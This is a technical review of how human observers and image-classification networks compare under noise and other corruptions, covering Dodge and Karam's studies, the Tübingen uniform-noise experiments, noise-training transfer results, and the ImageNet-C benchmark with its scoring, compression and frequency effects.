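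Dodge and Karam chose ten dog breeds from ImageNet, including the dalmatian, the basenji and the golden retriever, because related categories are hard to tell apart. Fifteen people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They looked through 250 clean photographs, 25 of each breed, for as long as they liked, with a median time of about 11 minutes. They then classified 50 new clean photographs as a check. Dodge and Karam excluded the data of one person who scored 8%, slightly worse than guessing. The others averaged 92.9%.

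The main test used 100 photographs with noise and another 100 with blur. The noise had five levels, from σ = 0.16 to σ = 0.78. This range extended far beyond the 2016 study's because people in preliminary tests were still highly accurate at σ = 0.39. Participants had no time limit and had to choose one of the ten breeds even if they were unsure. When they pointed at the name of a breed, its training photographs appeared on the screen, so they did not have to remember what each breed looked like.

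Each photograph first appeared at the highest noise level. Each time the participant chose the wrong breed, the photograph came back later with less noise, down to the clean version if necessary. After a correct answer, Dodge and Karam counted all lower noise levels as correct without testing them. This saved time and kept participants from seeing a clearer version of a photograph before a noisier one.

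The networks were VGG-16, Inception v3 (a successor to GoogleNet) and ResNet-50. All three had already learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include these ten breeds. Dodge and Karam replaced the last layer of each with a ten-output layer and trained it on the same 250 clean photographs that people had seen. They also fine-tuned versions of the networks on noisy copies, with σ between 0 and 0.78, and tested every network with the same descending procedure.

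On clean photographs, the networks matched or outperformed people. On noisy ones, people did best, followed by the fine-tuned networks and then the original networks. The paper plots accuracy at each noise level without tabulating it, but describes the fine-tuned networks as still well below people. Human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while network accuracy fell faster under noise.

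The noisy photographs still contained enough information for people to name many of the breeds, so the networks' additional errors came from the networks themselves. Dodge and Karam suggest that people rely on the animal's overall shape, whereas the networks' filters may respond to textures, which noise hides. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Whether people and networks made the same mistakes

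Dodge and Karam also tested whether people and networks confused the same breeds. With ten breeds there are 90 possible confusions, such as calling a border collie an Eskimo dog. They counted how often people and networks made each one and calculated the correlation between the two sets of counts. In general, they found no significant correlation. Unlike error consistency, this measure does not depend on which photographs caused the errors.

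Under strong noise, the original networks assigned nearly every photograph to the same one or two breeds. The fine-tuned networks did this much less. When a network does this, its answers will correlate poorly with people's, whatever the cause, because they hardly depend on the photograph.

The low correlation is weak evidence that people and networks represent images differently. Each network was tested on 100 noisy photographs at each level, so it could make at most 100 errors, spread over 90 possible confusions. Most counts would be zero, one or two, and random variation in counts this small would hide all but a strong relationship. At low noise levels, people also made too few errors for a reliable calculation. The paper acknowledges this limitation and says that a larger experiment would give better estimates.

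### Showing the image for a tenth of a second

People in the dog study could look at each picture for as long as they wanted and move their eyes around it, while the networks processed each picture once. In a 2017 workshop paper, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam removed some of this advantage by showing people each image for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement.

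Eight people took the test in a laboratory, after checks of their eyesight and colour vision. Each image appeared between two half-second displays of a small cross, and the participant then picked one of eight deliberately easy categories from Caltech101, such as butterfly, elephant or flamingo. The test again started with the strongest noise, and a correct answer also counted as correct for all lower levels.

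| | Dog breeds | Brief presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 10 similar breeds | 8 easy categories |
| People | 15 online, one excluded | 8 in a laboratory |
| Viewing time | unlimited | 100 milliseconds |
| Photographs tested with noise | 100 | 80 |
| Strongest noise | σ = 0.78 | σ = 0.78 |
| Human accuracy on clean images | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuned networks under noise | well below people | close to people, except at the highest levels |

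Even with the time limit, people were still far more accurate under noise than networks trained on clean images. They also beat the fine-tuned networks at the highest noise levels, but at most other levels those networks came close to human accuracy. ResNet-50 was the most accurate fine-tuned network under noise, and VGG-16 was the most accurate under blur. Fine-tuning also made ResNet-50's confusions between categories more similar to people's.

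The smaller gap cannot be attributed to viewing time, because the categories, participants and display also changed. Dodge and Karam point out that colour alone might be enough to recognise some of these categories. A flamingo, for example, would still be a large pink area under strong noise. That would make the task easier for networks as well as people. To isolate the effect of viewing time, an experiment would have to show the same photographs both briefly and without a time limit.

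The time limit also restricted only how long the image was shown. The eye and brain can keep processing an image briefly after it disappears, unless another pattern replaces it, and a small cross covers very little of the picture.

### How the design affects the result

The scoring procedure probably favoured people at the lower noise levels. Someone guessing blindly among ten breeds would score 10% at the highest noise level but 41% at the lowest, after up to five attempts at each photograph. A photograph came back only after a wrong answer, so a participant who recognised it could rule out the earlier choice. A blind guesser who never repeated a wrong answer would score 50% at the lowest level. A network has no memory of its previous attempts, and one that gives the same answer every time gains nothing from extra ones.

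Repeated guessing does not affect the results at the highest noise level, where everyone had one attempt at each photograph. It also has little effect where people were nearly always right at the first attempt. The brief-presentation study found that people had an advantage over fine-tuned networks at the highest noise levels, so repeated guessing is unlikely to explain all of that advantage.

The number of photographs limits precision more than the number of people does. An accuracy near 50% on 100 photographs has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and adding participants does not add photographs. A large gap like the one in the dog study can exceed this error, but the small differences between people and fine-tuned networks at moderate noise in the workshop study may not be real.

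Online testing makes it less certain what people saw. Dodge and Karam note that Mechanical Turk gives no control over viewing distance or screen brightness. A browser that shrinks a picture also reduces its noise, and sitting further from the screen has a similar effect. The laboratory study removed most of this uncertainty and still found people more accurate than the classifiers under the strongest noise. Neither study describes what happened to brightness values outside the range a screen can show. At σ = 0.78, just over half of all mid-grey pixels would fall outside that range, so people must have seen clipped noise.

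The choice of dog breeds makes the results hard to apply to other tasks. Breeds often differ in details that even low levels of noise hide, such as the shape of the ears or the texture of the coat, so people would probably tolerate more noise with broader categories. The networks had also learned these breeds in their original ImageNet training, while the participants had a few minutes of preparation and whatever they already knew about dogs.

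Participants may also have become better at recognizing noisy images during the test. They had no practice with such images beforehand, but each saw at least 100 in the dog study and could see up to 500. Any benefit would have been greatest at the lower noise levels, which came later. The fine-tuned networks had far more opportunity to learn, because their training supplied the correct label with every noisy image and drew new noise each time.

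The noise training used only 250 original photographs in the dog study and 200 in the workshop study, so its results are a poor estimate of what such training can achieve. Preliminary experiments in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a laboratory study that used uniform noise, found that fine-tuned networks could surpass people on noisy, low-contrast images.

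## Uniform noise in the laboratory: the Tübingen experiments

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Robert Geirhos and colleagues at the University of Tübingen controlled what people saw much more tightly than Dodge and Karam did in their dog study. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues extended the work from four kinds of image distortion to twelve, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), with 82,880 trials in all. Both papers report the same noise experiment, which had five observers. The noise was uniform, not Gaussian, and the photographs were grey and low in contrast, so the noise levels must be converted before comparing them with those in other studies.

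### Converting the noise levels

Uniform noise of width w adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel. The average squared change is w²/3, so the standard deviation σ is w/√3, or about 0.58w.

In both papers, Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% before adding the noise, by multiplying each brightness value by 0.3 and adding 0.35. All values then lay between 0.35 and 0.65, so noise up to w = 0.35 needed no clipping. The comparable noise at full contrast has a standard deviation of σ/0.3, or about 1.92w.

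| Width w | σ | Comparable σ at full contrast | Pixels clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.06 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.10 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.19 | none |
| 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.38 | none |
| 0.35 | 0.202 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.346 | 1.15 | 17.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.520 | 1.73 | 44.4% |

The σ values in the last two rows are those before clipping.

Whether the noise is uniform or Gaussian probably matters little. The average of 16 independent uniform errors already follows a bell curve closely, so an observer who averages over small areas faces nearly the same noise in both cases. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) provide direct evidence for one network, a standard ResNet-50, in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They increased random noise on ImageNet photographs until the network gave a wrong answer, and measured how far the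 noise had moved each image in pixel space. The median distance was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, or a σ of about 0.10 for both.

Dividing by the contrast is less safe because low contrast can itself reduce accuracy. AlexNet scored 84% on full-contrast grey images but 70% on noise-free 30%-contrast images. People scored over 90% at full contrast and 80.5% on the noise-free images in the noise experiment. Some of that human drop may have come from mixing easy and hard images at random in this experiment, which tends to lower people's accuracy.

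### What happened in a trial

Participants sat in a dark room, 123 cm from the screen, with their head on a chin rest. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a mask for another 200. The mask was high-contrast pink noise, which has more power at coarse scales than at fine ones. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons for everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, clock, dog and knife, and had to guess if they were unsure. A missing answer, which occurred in only 1.2% of trials, counted as an error.

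The mask was meant to make the comparison fairer. The networks processed each image in a single pass from the first layer to the last, but the brain also sends signals back from later stages to earlier ones. A mask limits this feedback as much as a behavioural experiment can.

Each participant saw 1,280 photographs, 160 at each of eight noise levels, and never saw the same one twice. This removed the advantage that people had in Dodge and Karam's procedure from guessing repeatedly. The five participants gave 800 answers per noise level, so the standard error was at most about 2 percentage points if the answers were independent. One of the five was an author of the study. Most of the other experiments had five or six participants.

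The 2017 study tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, all trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Geirhos and colleagues grouped the relevant categories under the 16 everyday names, so that any of more than a hundred dog breeds counted as "dog". The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already been trained on clean versions of them, which should have helped at least on clean images.

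### How far accuracy fell

| | No noise | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

Uniform noise of width 0.1 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and each network's by between 45 and 51. VGG-16 was far less accurate than people on these noisy images, although it was more accurate than they were on images without noise.

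Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise level at which each observer reached roughly the same accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 46% at w = 0.35 for people, 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet, so people tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks. Rescaled to full contrast, these noise levels range from a σ of about 0.12 for AlexNet to 0.67 for people.

The 2018 paper added two deeper networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People were still much more robust to uniform noise than the networks. Of the twelve distortions, only the mild colour changes affected people and networks about equally.

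### The collapse onto one category

At high noise levels, the networks gave nearly the same answer to every image. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that go to category i. All 16 categories appeared equally often. An observer who uses them equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. Entropy says nothing about whether the answers are right, since blind guessing also produces 4 bits.

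At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. The entropy of AlexNet's answers was therefore at most about 0.7 bits. From w = 0.6, AlexNet and GoogLeNet answered "bottle" almost every time. ResNet-152 did the same under strong noise in the 2018 paper. People still spread their guesses over most of the categories.

Accuracy alone would not show this difference, because a network that always answers "bottle" is right for one image in 16, the same rate as an observer who guesses at random.

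The networks' preferred categories did not match the category frequencies in ImageNet, so the networks were not just giving the most common answer, which would be a sensible strategy when an image contains no information. The preferences also changed with the network and the distortion. ResNet-152, for example, favoured "dog" and "bird" when the distortion scrambled the positions of an image's wave components. Under uniform noise, the networks' confidence fell at first but rose again at some of the higher noise levels.

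A network computes a probability for each category and normally picks the most probable one. Geirhos and colleagues instead flattened these probabilities and drew the answer from them at random, which spreads the answers out. With a ResNet-50 at w = 0.1, they did this until the entropy of its answers matched that of people's answers. Its accuracy fell below 10%, against 75% for people. The network's probabilities evidently contained too little information about the object for a different way of choosing answers to help.

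The 2017 paper suggests that networks treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. Neither paper tested this idea.

### Training networks on one distortion and testing on another

In 2018 the group trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights on the 16 categories. It trained some of them on images with a single type of distortion, such as uniform or salt-and-pepper noise, at randomly chosen strengths.

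Networks trained on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion by a large margin. Their answers also had an entropy close to 4 bits, even at noise levels where accuracy was low, so the collapse onto one category is not an unavoidable result of the ResNet-50 design. The accuracies may be inflated, however. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) object in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that the Tübingen group trained and tested the networks on the same photographs, so the networks could have benefited from remembering individual pictures.

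The advantage disappeared when the type of noise changed. A network trained on either salt-and-pepper or uniform noise was close to chance on the other. Two more networks each learned eight types of image at once, with only one of the two noises left out. They did well on everything in their training but scored 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained on it exceeded 70%. Geirhos and colleagues did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

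The low contrast may have made uniform and salt-and-pepper noise more different for a network than they look. The undamaged pixels all lay between 0.35 and 0.65, so any black or white pixel was noise. A network could learn to ignore such pixels and use the rest, but this would not work against uniform noise, which changes every pixel a little. A network trained on uniform noise could learn to average neighbouring pixels instead. For an observer who only averages, salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels is as harmful as Gaussian noise of σ = 0.93 at full contrast, which is stronger than uniform noise of width 0.35. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments did not examine what the networks had learned.

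### Evidence that noise training can carry over

Two later studies found that training on Gaussian noise does improve accuracy on other kinds of noise. Jang and colleagues, who also measured noise thresholds for people and networks, took a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on a mixture of clean and noisy images. It was clearly more accurate than the standard network on salt-and-pepper images made by the Tübingen method.

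Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on half of the images in every batch. Its accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, rose from 24% to 57%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. The training also helped with uniform noise, for which the median distance needed to produce an error rose from 39.1 to 74.9, compared with a rise from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise.

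They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, which learned the distribution of independent pixel noise most harmful to the classifier's accuracy. For the standard ResNet-50, the median distance at which this noise caused an error was only about 16. Alternately training the classifier and the noise network raised the classifier's median distance to about 137 for both Gaussian and uniform noise. A distance of 135 corresponds to Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 after clipping.

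### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Tübingen ResNet-50s | Jang's VGG-19 | Rusak's ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | trained on ImageNet | trained on ImageNet |
| Training noise | uniform or salt-and-pepper | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Comparable σ at full contrast | 0 to 1.73 for uniform noise | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary photographs mixed in | for some networks | yes | half of each batch |
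| New noise in the test | the other type | salt-and-pepper | impulse |
| Accuracy on the new noise | near chance, or 11% to 14% | clearly above the standard network | 57%, up from 24% |

Starting from a trained network seems to help, but it is not enough by itself. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network on Gaussian noise from scratch, and it did worse. But in preliminary experiments described in the 2017 Tübingen paper, further training of already trained networks on uniform noise did not improve their accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise.

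Clean images in training are not a complete explanation either. When Jang and colleagues trained only on noisy images, their network lost accuracy on clean ones, and mixing in clean images prevented this. That result does not show that clean images help a network cope with a new kind of noise. The Tübingen networks trained on eight types of image, including ordinary colour photographs, still failed on the noise left out of training.

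Noise strength alone is unlikely to account for the failure, although Rusak and colleagues point to it, saying that the Tübingen group used far stronger noise than they did. This is true relative to the contrast of the image, where the strongest Tübingen noise was more than three times as large. In units of brightness, the two were about equal, with a σ of 0.52 before clipping for the strongest uniform noise and 0.5 for Rusak and colleagues. However, Jang and colleagues trained at a signal-to-signal-plus-noise ratio (SSNR) of 0.2, meaning a mixture of 20% photograph and 80% noise. Their noise pattern had a σ of one sixth before mixing, so the comparable σ at full contrast is (0.8/6)/0.2 = 0.67, the same as uniform noise of width 0.35 in Tübingen. Five of the eight Tübingen training levels were weaker than that, including one with no noise.

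A comparison with Ford and colleagues shows how much the training procedure matters. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network from scratch, with a random σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained Inception v3 and used a fixed σ of 0.4 on half of the images. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 35% to 38% with Ford's procedure and from 39% to 59% with Rusak's. Ford's network improved by less than 4 points even on Gaussian noise, which it was trained on, so it had little robustness to transfer to impulse noise.

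None of these studies varied the network's starting point, the share of clean training images, and the type and strength of noise one at a time. These factors most likely act together. A network that already recognises objects and continues to train on clean images can learn to disregard moderate noise, while one trained from scratch under heavy noise may learn features that work only for that noise.

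Even the successful training did not help with every distortion. In Jang's experiments, training on Gaussian noise alone helped little with cloud-like noise that had the same frequency content as photographs, and vice versa. A version of VGG-19 trained on both kinds of noise and on clean images recognised vehicles in 102 photographs taken in bad weather better than the standard one did. Rusak's Gaussian-trained network improved on several kinds of blur but not on low contrast, and lost about 2 points on synthetic fog. Training on independent pixel noise thus carries over best to other fine-grained noise, which fits the way Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions.

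### Which way the confusions run

The 2017 paper compared which categories people and networks confused at noise levels where both were about equally accurate. Their patterns of confusion were similar with little or no noise but diverged as the noise grew, mainly because each network came to favour a few categories.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalysed the 2018 data to see whether confusions run more in one direction than the other. If an observer calls 12% of cats "dog" but only 4% of dogs "cat", that pair of categories has an asymmetry of 8 percentage points. The 16 categories form 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues define breadth as the share of pairs with any asymmetry, and strength as the average asymmetry among those pairs. A network that labels every image "bottle" has asymmetries in only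 the 15 pairs that include bottles, so its breadth is 12.5%, but its strength is the maximum of 100 points.

| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 points |
| All networks together | 54% | 14.1 points |
| Networks trained on one distortion and tested on it | 50% | 3.0 points |
| Networks trained on many distortions | 58% | 2.5 points |

These averages cover all the distortions and strengths, not only noise. People had small asymmetries in many pairs, while networks had larger ones in fewer pairs. Each person's average was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, far below the standard networks' 12 to 15, so the low human average did not come from pooling several people.

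The reanalysis also found that, across all conditions, the networks' excess errors fell on about five categories on average, compared with six for people. A larger share of the networks' errors fell in the single most popular category, but that category varied much more between distortions than it did for people. The "bottle" answers were therefore specific to particular networks tested with uniform noise, rather than a default for any difficult image.

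Training on distortions removed the networks' strong asymmetries but did not produce the human pattern. The remaining asymmetries were as weak as people's or weaker, and occurred in fewer pairs. This difference does not show up in entropy, which is close to 4 bits for both people and noise-trained networks. Part of the difference may reflect accuracy, because the trained networks made fewer errors than people and so had fewer chances to confuse any given pair.

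Caglar and colleagues found the same contrast in 15 newer models, using data from a 2021 follow-up to the Tübingen experiments. They selected the models whose errors most often fell on the same images as people's, and pooled the data across the strengths of each distortion. These models had asymmetries in about 50% of pairs, compared with 92% for people. A model can therefore fail on many of the same images as people and still give different wrong answers.

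## ImageNet-C: five fixed noise levels as a shared benchmark

Dodge and Karam and the Tübingen group each chose their own photographs, categories and noise levels, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a common test called ImageNet-C. It distorts the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, at five severities each, which makes 3.75 million test images (*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, 2019).

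### The corruptions and the noise levels

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at a camera sensor. Most of the other names describe what the distortion looks like.

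The benchmark is meant to test how networks cope with unfamiliar distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do to state it clearly. They supply four more corruptions, including speckle noise, for use during development.

Rusak and colleagues list the five values of σ for Gaussian noise. The same values appear in YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. This code adds an independent random number to each colour value and clips the result to the range 0 to 1.

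| Severity | σ for ImageNet photographs | Mid-grey values clipped | σ for 32 by 32 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | practically none | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | practically none | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 19% | 0.10 |

For ImageNet photographs, σ at each level is about 1.5 times its value at the previous level. Smaller images, such as CIFAR-10's, get weaker noise, which makes sense because the same σ hides more of a small image. "Severity 5" therefore means σ = 0.38 for ImageNet but 0.10 for CIFAR-10.

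### The corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each corruption by adding up its error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E is the network's error rate, A is AlexNet's, and the subscript is the severity. Papers usually multiply this corruption error by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption and lower scores are better. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

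For example, a standard ResNet-50 averages 29.3% accuracy on the Gaussian noise images, according to Rusak and colleagues, so its average error is 70.7%. The appendix of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* gives AlexNet's average error as 88.6%. Dividing 70.7 by 88.6 gives 0.80, or a score of 80. Dividing the averages gives the same result as dividing the sums because both averages cover five severities.

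Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio, to separate robustness from accuracy on clean photographs. For ResNet-50 this is (70.7 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04, or 104%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under Gaussian noise | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
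| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11.4% | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | about 21% | 89 | 114 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | about 23% | 87 | 104 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29.3% | 80 | 104 |

ResNet-50 was more than twice as accurate as AlexNet under noise, but it lost slightly more percentage points from its clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern across the other corruptions and concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. This conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, so it had fewer points to lose. It kept 20% of that accuracy under noise, while ResNet-50 kept 38% of its own.

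Some networks of the same period did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with more parallel paths in each layer, had almost the same clean error (22.9% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (68.2 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (88.6 against 105.0).

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% on brightness changes and 88.6% on Gaussian noise. Cutting a classifier's average error by one percentage point therefore lowers its brightness score by 1.8 points and its noise score by 1.1.

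The ResNet-50 figure of 29.3% is an average of very different accuracies at the five severities. In the noise-distance measurements by Rusak and colleagues, half of the test images had been misclassified by the time σ reached about 0.10, which lies between severities 1 and 2. If accuracy at those two severities averaged about 50%, it would average only about 15% at the other three. This is a rough estimate, because the distance measurements used freshly generated noise, whereas the benchmark images are compressed files.

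### What noise training gains and loses

Ford and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare an ordinary Inception v3 with one trained on Gaussian noise. The comparison was part of a wider argument that errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same geometric cause. They tested both networks on the released files and on corruptions applied in memory, where the program distorted each photograph and passed it to the network without saving it. Each figure below is accuracy averaged over five severities.

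| Corruption | In memory, ordinary | In memory, noise-trained | Files, ordinary | Files, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | 38.2% | 47.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | 35.9% | 35.8% |

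From memory, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 percentage points and on impulse noise by 28. It also improved accuracy on glass blur and pixelation, but lowered it by about 6 points each on fog and contrast. Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%.

The losses were larger on CIFAR-10. Training with noise of σ up to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 92% to 59% on reduced contrast and from 90% to 72% on fog. At the most severe contrast reduction, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 19%, compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

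### How compression changed the noise

Training on noise improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the noise was added in memory, but by less than 4 points on the released ImageNet-C files, which are compressed. The difference was greatest at severity 5, the strongest noise, where the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the files. In one example, it labelled a picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards. Ford and colleagues note that people find the two versions hard to tell apart.

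The released images are lightly compressed JPEGs. JPEG compression divides the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the finest patterns most coarsely and stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. This does little visible harm to an ordinary photograph, whose finest patterns are weak. White noise has as much power in the fine patterns as in the broad ones, so the rounding alters much more of it. After compression, the noise is no longer white, because the errors at neighbouring pixels are no longer independent.

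With compression, the ordinary network lost less than 4 points on Gaussian noise, while the noise-trained network lost 27. The noise-trained network had apparently learned to cope with exactly the kind of noise it saw in training, and a slight change to that noise removed most of the benefit.

This changes how to interpret the previous section's comparison of training procedures, which used the compressed files. Ford's network became robust to Gaussian noise, and that robustness carried over to impulse noise, but most of both was lost when the images were compressed. The procedure of Rusak and colleagues produced robustness that remained after compression, raising their Inception v3's accuracy on the compressed Gaussian noise files from 42.0% to 60.8%.

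An experimenter can thus set σ precisely and still show the network noise with different properties than intended. The saved files do give every network identical images, and Rusak and colleagues used them for reproducibility, as the benchmark's creators advised. Saving the images without lossy compression, as the CIFAR-10 version does, would also give every network identical images and would leave the noise white.

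*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) tested most of its models both ways, as Taori and colleagues had done, and sometimes found significant differences.

### Why noise training can hurt on fog and contrast

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain these gains and losses in terms of spatial frequency. Natural photographs have most of their power in broad, low-frequency patterns. White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it overwhelms fine, high-frequency detail first.

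A standard formula from signal processing shows how much of each frequency is worth keeping. If the photograph has power S at some frequency and the noise has power N, the best linear estimate of the original multiplies that frequency by

S / (S + N)

The power of photographs falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency. If S and N are equal at some frequency, the weight there is 0.5. At three times that frequency, S is a ninth as large and the weight is 0.1. At a third of that frequency, S is nine times as large and the weight is 0.9. Training on noise rewards a neural network for relying less on high frequencies, though the network does not have to follow this formula.

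Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs that kept only high-frequency detail, which people can barely see. The networks still classified more than 50% of test images correctly. Fine detail therefore helps networks name objects in clean photographs, even though noise easily destroys it.

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding one wave pattern at a time to test images, keeping the pattern's total size fixed, and recording the error rate. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with noise were much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest.

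They also trained ResNet-50 networks with filters applied to the input images. The low-pass filter removed high frequencies, and the high-pass filter removed only the very lowest frequencies. The next table gives accuracy with the corruptions applied in memory.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
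| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 56.6% |

The low-pass network was trained without noise, yet it had the same weaknesses on fog and contrast as the noise-trained network, which supports the frequency explanation for the losses. That explanation accounts for less of the gain on Gaussian noise, because the filter raised accuracy by only 4 points while noise training raised it by 25. Noise training must also make a network more robust to the noise that remains at low frequencies.

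Fog and contrast changes are mainly low-frequency changes. Fog adds a smooth, cloudy pattern. Reducing contrast moves every pixel value x towards the image's average colour m, giving m + c(x − m), where c is the fraction of contrast that remains. The change is therefore −(1 − c)(x − m), a scaled-down negative of the photograph, and is concentrated at low frequencies just as the photograph is. A network that has learned to ignore weak detail as noise may also ignore much of a faint photograph, which could be a second reason for the losses on low contrast. The filter experiment cannot separate these explanations.

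One of Yin's own experiments shows the limits of the frequency account. The group trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average power at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91% at the mildest fog level and from 74% to 46% at the most severe, whereas it should have risen if frequency content were all that mattered. This happened even though the network had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves.

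Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry much of their information at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as less straightforward to achieve, and notes that randomly disturbing low frequencies destroys a photograph's normal statistics.

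The trade-off is avoidable, as the last column of the table shows for AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automated search selected to improve clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because these overlap with the benchmark. The network still improved on noise, fog and contrast together, though its gain on Gaussian noise was about half that from noise training.

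### What the average over severities hides

On the compressed files, Ford's two networks had practically identical average accuracy for both fog and contrast, but these averages conceal opposite effects at individual severities.

| Corruption and severity | In memory, ordinary | In memory, noise-trained | Files, ordinary | Files, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
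| Fog, 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Contrast, 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Contrast, 4 | 30.7% | 17.3% | 16.2% | 13.1% |
| Contrast, 5 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 2.1% |

On the compressed ImageNet-C files, noise training slightly improved accuracy under mild fog and contrast reduction but lowered it under severe versions of both, and these effects cancelled out on average. On uncompressed images corrupted in memory, it lowered accuracy at every severity, most at the high ones. Rusak's noise-trained Inception v3 also showed no loss on fog or contrast, but its results come only from the compressed files, so they do not establish that its training would avoid the losses on uncompressed images.

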